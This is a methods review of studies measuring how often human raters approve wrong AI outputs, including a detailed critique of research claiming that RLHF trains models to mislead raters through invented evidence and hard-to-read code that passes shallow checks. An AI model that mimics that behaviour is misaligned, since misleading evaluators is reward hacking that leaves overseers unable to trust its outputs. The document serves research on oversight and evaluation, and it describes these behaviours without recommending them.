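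| Questions | Number | FAR at A | FAR at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 30 | 40% | 50% |
| Only A wrong | 30 | 20% | – |
| Only B wrong | 10 | – | 70% |
| All wrong answers | | 30% | 55% |

The FAR rose by 10 points on the shared questions and by 25 points overall. Training removed errors that were easy to spot, which alone would have raised the FAR from 30% to 40%. More convincing answers to the shared questions raised it to 50%, and the new errors raised it further, to 55%.

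The 10-point figure is relevant to whether training makes wrong answers to the same questions more convincing. The 25-point figure is the increase in the share of the model's mistakes that raters miss. Even the 10-point figure doesn't isolate persuasion, because the two checkpoints can make different mistakes on the same question, and one answer may be much longer than the other.

Questions with a faulty reference answer also tend to collect in the shared set, because when both checkpoints answer such a question correctly, both are marked wrong. If checkpoint A makes 300 real mistakes, 100 of them on questions that B also gets wrong, and 20 more questions have correct answers from both checkpoints marked wrong, those 20 are 6% of everything marked wrong for A but 17% of the shared set. Researchers who use this design should therefore recheck the labels of the shared questions first.

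### Inserted and natural errors

Researchers can avoid much of the work of finding errors by inserting them deliberately. An inserted error comes with a gold label, and because its location is known, researchers can check whether a rater rejected the output for the right reason. This check is useful because a rater who rejects almost everything will catch most errors by accident. In Mahmud's tests, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained the bug in only 41%.

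McAleese and colleagues used both inserted and natural errors. For one test set, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT. They asked the contractors to make sure that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this. The other set contained natural bugs from ChatGPT's labelling process, where the original rater had given the code a low score and described a clear problem.

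The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find than the natural ones. But the natural set contained only bugs that someone had already caught, so it excluded the errors that matter most for the FAR. A FAR measured on the natural set would probably be too low, as in the example of outputs that an earlier rater rejected.

The source of the errors also affected the comparison between critics. McAleese and colleagues trained their critic mostly on bugs that contractors had inserted. Its performance relative to ChatGPT was better on inserted bugs than on natural ones, because it had learned to overlook kinds of error that contractors rarely inserted. They acknowledge that inserted bugs differ considerably from the mistakes models naturally make.

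Researchers have continued to insert errors for practical reasons. *Tricky²* (2026) extends a collection of human-written buggy programs by having two OpenAI models each add one bug of a specified type. It acknowledges that natural model errors would be more realistic but describes collecting them at scale as infeasible.

Mahmud compared real bugs with inserted ones on 42 hardware designs. Each design had one version with a real bug made by an AI model and another in which a program had changed a single operator. The 12 AI reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 inserted ones (1.8%). They rejected the correct versions about equally often in both tests. Mahmud suggests that a changed operator is easy to see, while a model's own bug is in code written to look right.

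The reported p-value, below 0.001, probably overstates the evidence, because the 504 verdicts on real bugs cover only 42 different bugs. The reviewers were AI models, and people may respond differently.

Inserted bugs were thus harder to catch than natural ones in OpenAI's study and easier in Mahmud's. This makes sense because OpenAI's contractors were trying to fool a critic, and a person had already caught the natural bugs in that study. Mahmud's inserted bugs were simple automatic changes. So no single factor can convert a FAR for inserted errors into one for natural errors.

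Inserted errors are particularly unsuitable for testing whether a model learns to mislead raters. Training on human approval can make the model's own mistakes more convincing, but it doesn't affect mistakes that a contractor adds afterwards. Inserted errors work better for tracking changes in the raters, because researchers can reuse the same errors throughout the study.

Natural errors are easier to collect where a computer can check the output. In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues had ChatGPT attempt difficult programming problems repeatedly until they had one solution to each that passed the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed, without running the code, and became less accurate as the problems got harder. This design labels natural errors reliably, but half the solutions shown are correct, a far higher share than in the model's ordinary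 output.

### Raters who pass a test

Many studies admit only raters who do well on a qualifying test. For instance, half the raters in a pool might have a FAR of 20% and the other half 40%. A researcher shows each rater ten wrong outputs and admits those who catch at least eight.

| | FAR |
|---|---|
| Whole pool | 30% |
| Admitted raters, on the qualifying test | 14% |
| Admitted raters, in the study itself | 24% |

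About 42% of the raters in the pool pass the qualifying test. Their FAR rises from 14% on the test to 24% in the study because some of them passed by luck, which is regression to the mean again. Including the test in the results would make the raters look better than they are.

Whether 24% is the right figure depends on who labels the training data. If the developer uses the same test to hire raters, the study should use it too. If the developer hires from the whole pool, the study underestimates the FAR by 6 points. McAleese and colleagues avoided this mismatch by drawing their contractors from the pool that labelled ChatGPT's training data. They say that better reviewers surely exist, but theirs are representative of the experienced contractors used in production.

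Researchers who must screen raters can still estimate the FAR for the whole pool by admitting a random tenth of those who fail the screening and giving each of them a weight of ten. The estimate will be imprecise if few such raters are admitted.

Letting raters skip outputs can also bias the sample. If they skip the outputs they find hardest, the FAR on the rest will be lower than the FAR on all the outputs. The contractors in OpenAI's study declined only 4% of tasks, mostly because the tasks were broken or not in English.

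### The AI's least confident verdicts

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually clear example of selection by difficulty, because people rated both the hard subset and the rest. They judged whether individual sentences from Google's Gemini chatbot were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker also judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable verdicts that agreed with the most common one. The researchers wanted to know whether accuracy would improve if people took over when the AI was unsure.

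They had 475 people rate all 1,918 sentences, with about 5.5 ratings per sentence in the analysis. The AI's confidence was 62% or lower on 280 sentences. The figures for the remaining sentences follow from the other two rows:

| Sentences | Number | Majority of human raters correct | AI correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low AI confidence | 280 | 71.3% | 60.5% |
| All others | 1,638 | about 82% | about 92% |
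| All | 1,918 | 80.6% | 87.7% |

If people had rated only the 280 sentences, a reader might have concluded that people were right 71% of the time and more accurate than the AI. On the full set, people were right 81% of the time but less accurate than the AI. Each comparison is correct for the sentences it covers. Using people's verdicts on the low-confidence sentences and the AI's on the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%, better than either alone.

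Human accuracy depends on the share of inaccurate sentences as well as on how hard the errors are to spot. That share may differ in the subset of 280 sentences, so the drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that the subset's errors were harder to spot. The full set isn't a random sample either, because Jain and colleagues dropped any sentence that at least one of three expert labellers said did not need assessment.

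The improvement from 87.7% to 89.3% may also be slightly overstated. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it was among those with the best combined accuracy on these same sentences, and they acknowledge that they had no separate data for choosing it. This is a milder form of the problem with highlighting the checkpoint that has the largest gap.

Jain and colleagues recruited raters from an online pool screened for general competence but not fact-checking skill, and required them to pass a short quiz about the task. The average individual rater, working without help, was right on 82.7% of the full set in a later round, up from 75.1% in the first. The researchers attribute the rise to practice, though weaker raters may also have dropped out.

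On the 280 sentences, the majority was right 71.3% of the time without help in the first round and 84.5% of the time in a later experiment where people saw evidence the AI had found. Anyone from the earlier experiments could join the later one, so the 13-point rise may partly reflect practice or the return of better raters. A cleaner test assigned separate groups of raters to each condition over the same period, and individual accuracy was 67.3% without the evidence and 73.3% with it.

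### When to oversample hard items

Oversampling hard items is reasonable when researchers are interested in those items or expect to find most of the errors there. They need to give every output a known chance of selection, record that chance and weight the results accordingly.

Jain and colleagues could have had people rate all 280 low-confidence sentences and a random 280 of the others. The unweighted accuracy would have been about 77%, which matches neither group nor the full set. Each sentence in the random 280 would have had a 17% chance of selection, so it would count as 5.85 sentences. This weighting would bring the estimate back to about 81%, with ratings for fewer than a third of the sentences.

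For the FAR, oversampling can provide many more wrong outputs, but weighting reduces the benefit. Consider 10,000 outputs, of which an automatic checker flags 1,000. Of the flagged outputs, 40% are wrong, compared with 2% of the rest. Researchers can afford to have raters judge 1,000 outputs:

| Sample | Wrong outputs in the sample | Equivalent number of equally weighted wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
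| 1,000 at random | 58 | 58 |
| 500 flagged, 500 others | 210 | 83 |

The equivalent number in the last column is a standard approximation, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Each flagged output has a weight of 2 and each unflagged output has a weight of 18, so an unusual verdict on just one of the ten wrong outputs in the unflagged group can move the FAR by about 3 points. If the researchers wanted the FAR for flagged outputs only, all 200 wrong outputs in that group would count equally and the benefit would be much larger.

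Weighting can't correct for outputs that had no chance of being selected. If the researchers had sampled only flagged outputs, they would have no information about the 180 wrong outputs that the checker missed, which raters might also miss more often. Weighting also can't undo the prevalence effect. Wrong outputs make up 21% of the oversampled set instead of 5.8%, which may lower the FAR.

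## How well does the best-known study of raters before and after training hold up?

Wen and colleagues had raters judge outputs from models before and after RLHF. They claim that raters made more mistakes on the trained models' outputs, and that standard RLHF has this effect. These claims need separate checks because the second is justified only if the training was typical. In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll disputed the second claim in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* after examining the study's code.

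### Two tasks and three rewards

The question-answering task used passages from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension dataset from the section on time limits. Wen and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. The model, based on Meta's Llama-2-7B, chose an option and argued for it. In the programming task, a model based on DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote Python solutions to problems from APPS, a collection of algorithmic puzzles. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem, 34 on average. Both models have about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

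There were three training set-ups, each with its own reward:

| Set-up | What the training rewarded |
|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | High scores from a reward model fitted to people's judgements of answers and arguments in an earlier study |
| Questions, general reward | High scores from a reward model fitted to 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two chatbots |
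| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests for the problem |

The programming reward was a fixed rule because there were too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model. Wen and colleagues based the rule on a pilot in which their raters mostly checked programs with simple tests of their own, 2.4 per program on average. The rule's verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between raters.

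For the questions, 35 freelancers had 3 minutes to read an argument, consult the passage and decide which answer was right. For the programs, ten computer science or electronic engineering students had 10 minutes each and could run the code on their own test cases. Raters chose one of five confidence levels, from 0% to 100%, and anything above 50% counted as approval. For each task, Wen and colleagues sampled 250 questions and compared the models' outputs before and after RLHF.

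| Set-up | Approval | Overall error rate | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues write in their abstract that the FAR rose by "24.1%" and "18.3%", which are percentage points. In relative terms, the share of wrong outputs that raters approved rose by about 60% in both cases.

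The raters' comments suggest why. Before RLHF, the question-answering model often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, it argued more consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex control flow. They also contained fewer of the obvious edge-case errors that raters looked for first. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests. Wen and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the effect, so the examples don't show how common each pattern was.

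### False rejections and worse-than-chance verdicts

The study's four measures are correctness, approval, overall error and the FAR. They don't include the FRR, but the published figures show roughly how false rejections changed. The gap is false approvals minus false rejections, and the overall error rate is their sum. Correctness barely changed, and if it stayed exactly the same, then

rise in false approvals = ½ × (rise in error + rise in approval)

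rise in false rejections = ½ × (rise in error − rise in approval)

with everything as a share of all outputs. This gives:

| Set-up | False approvals, % of all outputs | False rejections, % of all outputs | Implied change in FAR | Implied change in FRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +11 points | +5 points | +22 points | +10 points |
| Questions, general reward | +8 points | −1 point | +17 points | −2 points |
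| Programming | +14 points | 0 | +22 points | 0 |

The last two columns assume that half of the answers and 65% of the programs were wrong, which roughly matches the accuracies that Chandna and colleagues give for the general-reward model and for the programming model before RLHF. The results are rough. For each percentage point that correctness rose, half a point would move from false approvals to false rejections.

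The implied figures suggest that the raters' sensitivity fell, meaning they became worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, not just more lenient. If only their criterion had shifted, the FRR would have fallen considerably as the FAR rose, but the FRR hardly moved in two set-ups and rose in the third. This fits the explanation that wrong outputs became harder to recognise.

The overall error rate of 58.5% is the most surprising figure. Flipping a coin for each question would give an error rate of 50%, and careless verdicts can only move the rate towards 50%. A general tendency to approve doesn't explain it either, since approving everything would also give an error rate of 50% if half of the answers were wrong. To reach 58.5%, raters had to approve wrong answers about 17 percentage points more often than right ones. The tempting wrong options may have contributed, but the same kind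 of question produced an error rate of only 42.9% before RLHF.

### The questions behind each figure

Wen and colleagues first drew 100 questions that the models before and after RLHF both got right and 100 that both got wrong. They then added 50 that only one of the two got right. To calculate correctness, approval and overall error, they reweighted the verdicts to represent the full set of questions.

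The 50 extra questions may carry a lot of weight. If two models are each right half the time, independently of each other, they differ on half of all questions. Each of the 50 questions would then count four times as much as each of the other 200, and the reweighted results would be about as precise as those from 160 equally weighted questions. On that assumption, even if the verdicts are independent, the 95% interval around the 58.5% error rate is about 51% to 66%, and its lower end is only just above chance.

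The FAR is based only on questions that both models got wrong, presumably about 100 in each set-up. The implied changes in the table above cover all wrong outputs, including those that training removed or introduced. They are somewhat smaller than the published rises for question answering (22 and 17 points instead of 24) and somewhat larger for programming (22 instead of 18). Restricting the FAR to shared failures therefore probably didn't create the effect, and the resulting bias seems to have differed between the tasks.

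This comparison is unusually clean for the questions because each has only two options. When both models are wrong, they give the same wrong answer, and only the arguments for it differ. The comparison is less clean in programming, where two failed solutions to the same problem can contain completely different bugs.

The initial question-answering model had a FAR of 41.0% in one comparison and 46.7% in the other, probably because each trained model shared a different set of failures with it. The difference of almost 6 points indicates roughly how much the FAR can vary with the choice of questions.

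About half or more of the outputs were wrong, so the prevalence effect and a few mistaken gold labels, which earlier sections discussed, can't have had much influence here.

### Screening, pay and "unsure"

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for the question-answering task and kept 35 after a training phase of 10 judgements each. They removed people with very low accuracy, particularly those who seemed to agree with the model blindly. For the programming task, they hired 20 and kept 10 after removing people who submitted answers that looked like ChatGPT's or who tested the code carelessly.

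The screening probably lowered the FAR and made its rise after RLHF larger. A person who approves everything has a FAR of 100% both before and after RLHF, so including such people makes any change smaller. In the extreme case, if all ten people removed from the question-answering task would have approved every answer, the FAR under the task-specific reward would have risen from 54% to 73% with them included, a rise of 19 points instead of 24.

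Counting "unsure" as a rejection has a similar effect. It lowers the FAR because unsure raters are treated as having rejected wrong outputs. It also exaggerates the rise if RLHF made raters less likely to be unsure. For example, suppose raters were unsure about 20% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 10% afterwards. Counting each "unsure" as half an approval would give an FAR of 51% before RLHF and 70% afterwards, again a rise of 19 points. If they were unsure equally often about both models' wrong answers, the rise would stay at 24 points.

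The pay discouraged raters from answering "unsure". In the programming task, a verdict with full confidence earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, a verdict with 75% confidence earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong, and "unsure" earned $2. A rater with no idea whether a program worked could therefore expect $5 from guessing with full confidence, $3 from guessing with 75% confidence and $2 from answering "unsure". For the questions, a correct verdict earned $3 and any other answer earned $1.50, so guessing again paid more. Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged "unsure" answers, and they warn that the confidence levels are not true probabilities. Guessing replaces some rejections with approvals, which raises the FAR, but it should affect both models similarly unless one leaves raters unsure more often.

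### The time limit and the effort checks

To check whether raters made more mistakes after RLHF because they tried less hard, Wen and colleagues compared the time raters spent on each model's outputs. On the questions, raters used the full three minutes for both models. On the programs, they averaged 558 seconds for the trained model and 540 for the initial one, and they wrote slightly more tests, and more varied ones, for the trained model.

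The extra tests are good evidence that raters didn't put less effort into the programming task. The times are weaker evidence because raters had at most three minutes. If they always used the full three minutes, their times can't be used to tell whether one model's answers needed more checking. At normal speed, a rater can read only about a fifth of an average passage in that time, so the limit must have increased the error rates for both models. If the trained model wrote longer arguments, the limit would also have exaggerated the rise in the error rate.

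The following table gives the likely direction of each bias:

| Feature of the study | Effect on the FAR | Effect on its rise |
|---|---|---|
| FAR only where both models were wrong | Unclear | Probably somewhat larger for questions, smaller for programming |
| Screening of raters | Lower | Probably larger |
| "Unsure" counted as rejection | Lower | Larger if RLHF made raters less often unsure |
| Pay that discouraged "unsure" | Higher | Probably small |
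| Short time limits | Higher | Larger if the trained model's outputs took longer to check |

Several of these biases would enlarge the rise, but none seems able to produce all of it. For example, "unsure" responses could account for the full 24 points only if raters were unsure about nearly half of the initial model's wrong answers and none of the trained model's.

### One hundred shared failures

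With about 100 wrong outputs per model and independent verdicts, the 24-point rise in the FAR under the task-specific reward has a 95% interval of about 11 to 37 points. For programming, the interval is about 5 to 32 points.

These figures assume one verdict per output, which fits the 150 hours that Wen and colleagues report for the whole human study. Judging every output in the main comparisons once would take about 50 hours for the questions and 76 for the programs, which leaves little time for second verdicts. With one verdict per output, each student would have judged about ten shared failures from each model.

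Clustering by student widens the interval for programming. If different students had judged each model, an ICC of 0.1 would have widened it from ±13 to ±18 points, about the size of the measured rise. The same students judged both models, so the true interval is probably narrower than ±18 points. Clustering by rater matters less for the questions because each rater judged only about three shared failures from each model.

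Wen and colleagues also tested whether a few unusually gullible raters could explain the result. They compared each person's error rate on the two models and ran a paired t-test across raters:

| Set-up | Raters whose error rate rose | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 71% | 0.003 |
| Questions, general reward | 76% | 0.003 |
| Programming | 90% | 0.049 |

The share of raters who got worse shows that one or two people didn't produce the whole effect. But these tests concern the overall error rate, while the best-known finding is the rise in the FAR. They also account only for variation among raters, so they don't show that the result would hold for another set of questions.

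The programming result is the least certain. If the students' average increase was close to the reported 14.4 points, a p-value of 0.049 implies a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to about 29 points. The result would also no longer be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing three set-ups, while the other two results would still be significant.

The p-value of 0.003 for the general-reward result is puzzling. With 250 independent verdicts per model, a rise from 40.8% to 48.2% has a standard error of about 4.4 points and would not be significant. A p-value that low requires a more precise estimate or a larger rise. The t-test may have used unweighted verdicts, or some outputs may have had several verdicts. Readers could check this with the individual verdicts.

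### Blinding and the comparison with true correctness

The design also has strengths. Raters did not know which model had produced an output, so they couldn't expect more from the trained one. Wen and colleagues assigned problems at random and never showed anyone the same problem twice, which limits distortion from practice and fatigue if raters judged both models during the same period.

The most useful check was a separate training run that rewarded true correctness. The question-answering model was rewarded only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. Correctness improved, and the FAR rose much less than it had under the original rewards. It should have risen just as much if reinforcement learning made wrong outputs more convincing whatever the reward. Wen and colleagues conclude that the flaws in the original rewards taught the models to exploit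 human weaknesses.

This comparison used a random 160 of the 250 questions, so it is less precise than the main result. Training did not reward the question-answering model for explaining its answers well, and its poor explanations often led raters to answer "unsure". Because "unsure" counted as a rejection, part of the smaller rise in the FAR comes from the scoring rule. The programming task gives a better comparison because raters became more confident and better calibrated on it.

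Kirchner and colleagues, by contrast, found that training a model only for correctness made its solutions harder to judge. Rewarding correctness may therefore protect raters in some tasks but not others.

### Missing text in the training code

Chandna and colleagues re-ran the question-answering experiment to build on it. When they trained with the general reward, they reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. However, each of their trained models chose one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The released model from before RLHF also answered B 88.5% of the time.

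They traced this to the code, which cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, and it classified about 86–88% of the cut stories as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o can make mistakes, but a cut this large would remove most of the evidence.

The reward model received the question, the two options and the language model's argument, but not the story, so it couldn't check the argument against the text. Because the language model could rarely work out the right answer and the reward model could rarely recognise it, training could do little to improve accuracy, but it could still make arguments sound better.

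Chandna and colleagues then fixed the set-up for the general reward by giving both models the full story, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can handle much longer texts, and having the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% before RLHF to 72% afterwards. In the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

The researchers also ran the new model and prompts with the story's text missing again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story explains most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, even though the text was still missing. This contradicts their statement that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original pattern. The newer model or the new prompts must also have mattered, but the researchers did not have the computing budget to find out which.

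The code for the programming task had a milder version of the problem. It cut off 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, too few for some of the reference solutions. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the limit encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read. They did not retrain the programming model, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

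They also did not repeat the human study. Their experiments show that a repaired pipeline can make a model more accurate, but not whether its remaining wrong answers would fool more people. A model can become both more accurate and more persuasive. They do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they expect the flaws to have inflated the reported effects considerably.

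### The original authors' reply

The original authors replied that they had made the reward model flawed on purpose. They wanted to simulate supervision by people who can't check everything and see whether the resulting model would mislead human raters. They had not instructed the model to deceive anyone, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. In their view, a reward that a model can exploit doesn't make the resulting behaviour intentional.

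They defended the missing text on practical grounds. Popular training software often shortens inputs, and many companies lack the computing power for long texts, though leading developers may have it. They withheld the story from the reward model because people with limited time can't check a long article for every answer, and because earlier research on AI debate had also used judges who could not see the text.

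The point about intention is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether the training was typical, because a pipeline can prevent a model from learning the right answer without anyone intending it to. Wen and colleagues described their pipeline as standard RLHF. According to Chandna and colleagues, the Wen paper didn't mention that the stories were shortened or that the reward model had no access to them.

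The argument about limited time is also hard to reconcile with the experiment. The people whose judgements were used for the task-specific reward had no time limit and had other help, such as verified quotations. The raters in the final study could consult the passage for three minutes. The reward model had none of these aids, so invented evidence could more easily cause errors in its scores than in either group's judgements.

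### Measured errors and typical training

The missing text does not affect the measurement of rater error, because raters saw the passage and judged real outputs from both models without knowing which model wrote them. They approved more of the wrong outputs after RLHF. The evidence that these models misled these raters is fairly strong for question answering and weaker for programming. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, and the true rise could easily be half the published 24 points.

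The study is weaker evidence about typical RLHF, especially for the questions, where the model had little chance of earning its reward by answering correctly. It is a relevant warning for developers who train a model on tasks it can't solve, using a reward that can't detect mistakes. But it is a poor basis for estimating how much RLHF increases the FAR when the model has the information it needs to solve the task and the reward is based on enough information to detect mistakes.

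This criticism applies less to the programming result because most problem descriptions were complete and the reward could detect at least some errors. But Wen and colleagues did not use a learned reward model. They studied how their raters tested programs, rewarded a model for passing similar tests, and then had raters test its programs. This shows how a model can learn to satisfy a shallow check. A reward model fitted to many people's preferences might match the habits of any one group of raters less closely, which would make the effect smaller.

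No later study appears to have had people judge a model before and after RLHF with the missing text restored. Such a study would need more questions than the original. If the two models had accuracies of 49% and 72% and made mistakes independently, both would be wrong on only about 14% of questions. Finding 100 questions that both got wrong would take about 700 questions, and the 95% interval for the rise in the FAR would still be about ±13 points.

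## Which existing reporting standards apply to studies of raters?

A table of the raters' verdicts against the gold labels would settle several open questions about the study by Wen and colleagues. A medical reporting standard already requires such a table for studies of diagnostic tests, and language researchers and AI safety researchers have also drawn up standards. None of these standards was designed for studies of how accurately people judge a model's outputs, but together they cover much of what a reader of such a study needs to know.

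### Standards for diagnostic accuracy

A study of raters has almost the same structure as a study of a medical test. Outputs correspond to patients, wrong outputs to patients with the disease, and the rater's verdicts to test results. The gold label corresponds to the "reference standard", the best available way to establish whether a patient has the disease. *STARD 2015* (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy; Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every report on a diagnostic test should include.

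The most useful item for rater studies is a cross-tabulation of the test results and the reference standard. For raters, this is the four-cell table from the first section, from which a reader can calculate the FAR, FRR, base rate, overall error rate and gap. Wen and colleagues left out the FRR, which readers could have calculated from this table.

Several items on selection require authors to state whether the patients were a consecutive, random or convenience series, whether earlier test results influenced who was included, and how many patients remained at each stage. A researcher who kept only the outputs that had fooled earlier raters would have to disclose this. Authors must also report how severe the disease was in those who had it. The equivalent in a study of raters would be how subtle the errors were. Other items cover blinding and the handling of indeterminate results, such as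 a verdict of "unsure".

STARD is weaker on the people who read the test. Authors must describe the test in enough detail for others to repeat it, which could include the raters' training, pay and time limit, but STARD doesn't list any of these. Its eligibility criteria apply to patients, so authors could dismiss a quarter of their raters for poor work without reporting it. STARD also has no item on repeated verdicts from the same person. In the earlier example of ten raters with 1,000 verdicts, authors could treat the verdicts as independent, report a confidence interval of ±3 points instead of ±9, and still satisfy the item on precision.

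Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) extend STARD (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy) to tests that use AI in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. They consulted more than 240 people and added or modified 18 items. Under the STARD-AI checklist, researchers must describe the experience and background of the people who labelled the data, and state whether the disease is as common in their data as it would be in practice. Under the same rule, a study of raters would have to disclose that it used a set with 50% wrong outputs to represent a product with 5%.

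Another STARD-AI item requires authors to describe how they processed their data before the test. If Wen and colleagues had applied it to the training of their models, they would have had to report that their code shortened the stories. But STARD-AI is an extension for studies in which the AI is the test, so it adds little about the people who serve as the test in a rater study.

### Standards for agreement between raters

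The Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS), published in 2011, have 15 items and cover raters in detail. Authors must specify the population of raters they are interested in, how they sampled raters and decided on the number, and what training and experience the raters had. They must also report whether the raters worked independently, how many repeated ratings they gave and how much time passed between them. GRRAS has no item on gold labels, because researchers can measure agreement without them.

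Oster, Carney and colleagues (2013), in *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology*, used GRRAS to describe a study that compares pathologists' readings of breast biopsies with one another and with a consensus diagnosis by three experts. They recommend adding items to GRRAS on how researchers established the correct diagnosis and on the population the cases came from.

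Oster and colleagues describe their own test set thoroughly. They chose biopsies at random within groups defined by the woman's age, breast density and original diagnosis. They included extra cases of two less common conditions that pathologists find hard to classify, and planned to adjust for this in the analysis. Experts reviewed 336 cases, and the researchers chose 240 of these and divided them into four sets of similar difficulty. They also explain how they chose the numbers of cases and pathologists. From this information, a reader can tell that the raw error rate will overstate the rate in ordinary practice, and can see how to correct for the mix of cases. However, the correction would not remove a prevalence effect, and Oster and colleagues warn that pathologists may perform differently on a test set than at work.

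In *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, Pittelkow, Mönch and colleagues (2026) describe a literature review that will inform GRRAS-COSMIN, a replacement for GRRAS. One of their reasons for replacing it is that researchers still confuse agreement with reliability. Agreement is the degree to which ratings are identical, while reliability is how well they distinguish one item from another. The earlier examples of high agreement with low kappa show the difference. The review covers health, psychology and education, so the new guidelines may not address problems specific to model outputs.

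### Standards for language and AI evaluations

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) provides a form for recording the details of a single experiment in which people evaluate the output of language software. The form uses multiple-choice questions where possible, which makes experiments easier to compare. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), a paper on planning studies in natural language processing (NLP), selects 20 of the form's questions. They cover how the researchers chose the outputs, what statistical power the sample has, how they trained the evaluators, and how freely the evaluators could decide when and how quickly to work. The answer to the last question should show whether there was a time limit. None of the 20 concerns the base rate or the quality of gold labels, perhaps because people often evaluate qualities such as fluency, which have no gold label.

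*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria for how AI developers should report tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities, such as those that could help someone make a weapon. Some people take the same test as the model to provide a human baseline, and others grade the model's answers.

For a human baseline, developers must report at least the number of participants, their qualifications, the time they had and the resources they could use. For full credit, they must also describe how they recruited and motivated the participants and how long people spent on a typical question. For graders, the criteria cover qualifications, recruitment, instructions, blinding, the number of graders per answer, and agreement. A developer could get full credit without reporting how long graders took or the order in which they saw the answers, although both details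 appear in a sample text that McCaslin and colleagues wrote to illustrate good reporting.

Raters in an accuracy study judge a model's outputs, as graders do, but researchers score them against the right answers, as they would score participants in a baseline. The baseline criteria suit them better than the grader criteria, which treat people's verdicts as the standard and require only a measure of agreement. STREAM's criterion on answer keys, which covers who wrote the key and whether anyone checked it, can apply to gold labels.

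McCaslin and colleagues refer readers to 2025 guidance by Wei and colleagues for more detail on baselines. They cite its advice to choose the number of participants with a power calculation, and its warning that people sometimes take a shortened version of the test, which makes their scores harder to compare with the model's.

A newer framework, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), covers the validity of the correct answers, how representative the items are, and the training and quality control of judges. It states these requirements in general terms, so authors could report that they "screened raters for quality" without stating how many failed.

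In the following table, "no" means that a standard doesn't mention the matter, although authors might still report it under a more general item.

| | STARD 2015 | STARD-AI | GRRAS | Human Evaluation Datasheet (20 selected questions) | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Yes, from the cross-tabulation | Yes, including whether it matches practice | No | No | No |
| Sampling of outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
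| Time limits | No | No | No | Yes | For baselines but not graders |
| Order of outputs | No | No | No | No | Only in sample text |
| Screening of raters | No | No | Partly: training and experience | Partly: training, background and quality checks | Partly: qualifications and recruitment |
| Clustering by rater | No | No | Partly: numbers of raters and repeated ratings | No | No |
| Gold-label quality | Method and blinding | Method, blinding and who labelled | No | No | Who wrote the answer key and how they checked it |

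None of these lists would require a study to disclose that every rater saw checkpoint A in the first week and checkpoint B in the third. They also don't require an analysis that allows for clustering, or a statement of what raters knew about the share of wrong outputs. Three of them cover how researchers produced the gold labels, but none requires an estimate of how often the labels are wrong. Studies of raters would therefore need additional items even if authors combined all five lists.

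### How much do researchers report now?

In the ReproHum project, research groups repeat published human evaluations of language software. For example, *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024) repeats an evaluation of automatically generated explanations for fact-checking. *EvalCards* (2025), a reporting framework, cites two 2023 papers by Belz and colleagues on the reproducibility of human evaluations. The title of one refers to "missing information, unresponsive authors, experimental flaws" and to the impossibility of assessing whether earlier evaluations are reproducible. The title of the other refers to a "reproducibility crisis".

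Original authors can sometimes supply missing details. *With a Little Help from the Authors* (2023) repeated an evaluation of software that detects translation errors, and two researchers are thanked in its acknowledgements for their help. Readers can't rely on such help, especially years later.

Authors seldom mention details missing from their own papers. *What Limits Us?* (2026) analyses the limitations that NLP researchers report in their work. Only 181 papers, or 1.13%, mentioned a reproducibility gap such as insufficient documentation or missing experimental settings. This count is probably a poor measure of how common such gaps are, because authors who forget to report a time limit are unlikely to list the omission as a limitation.

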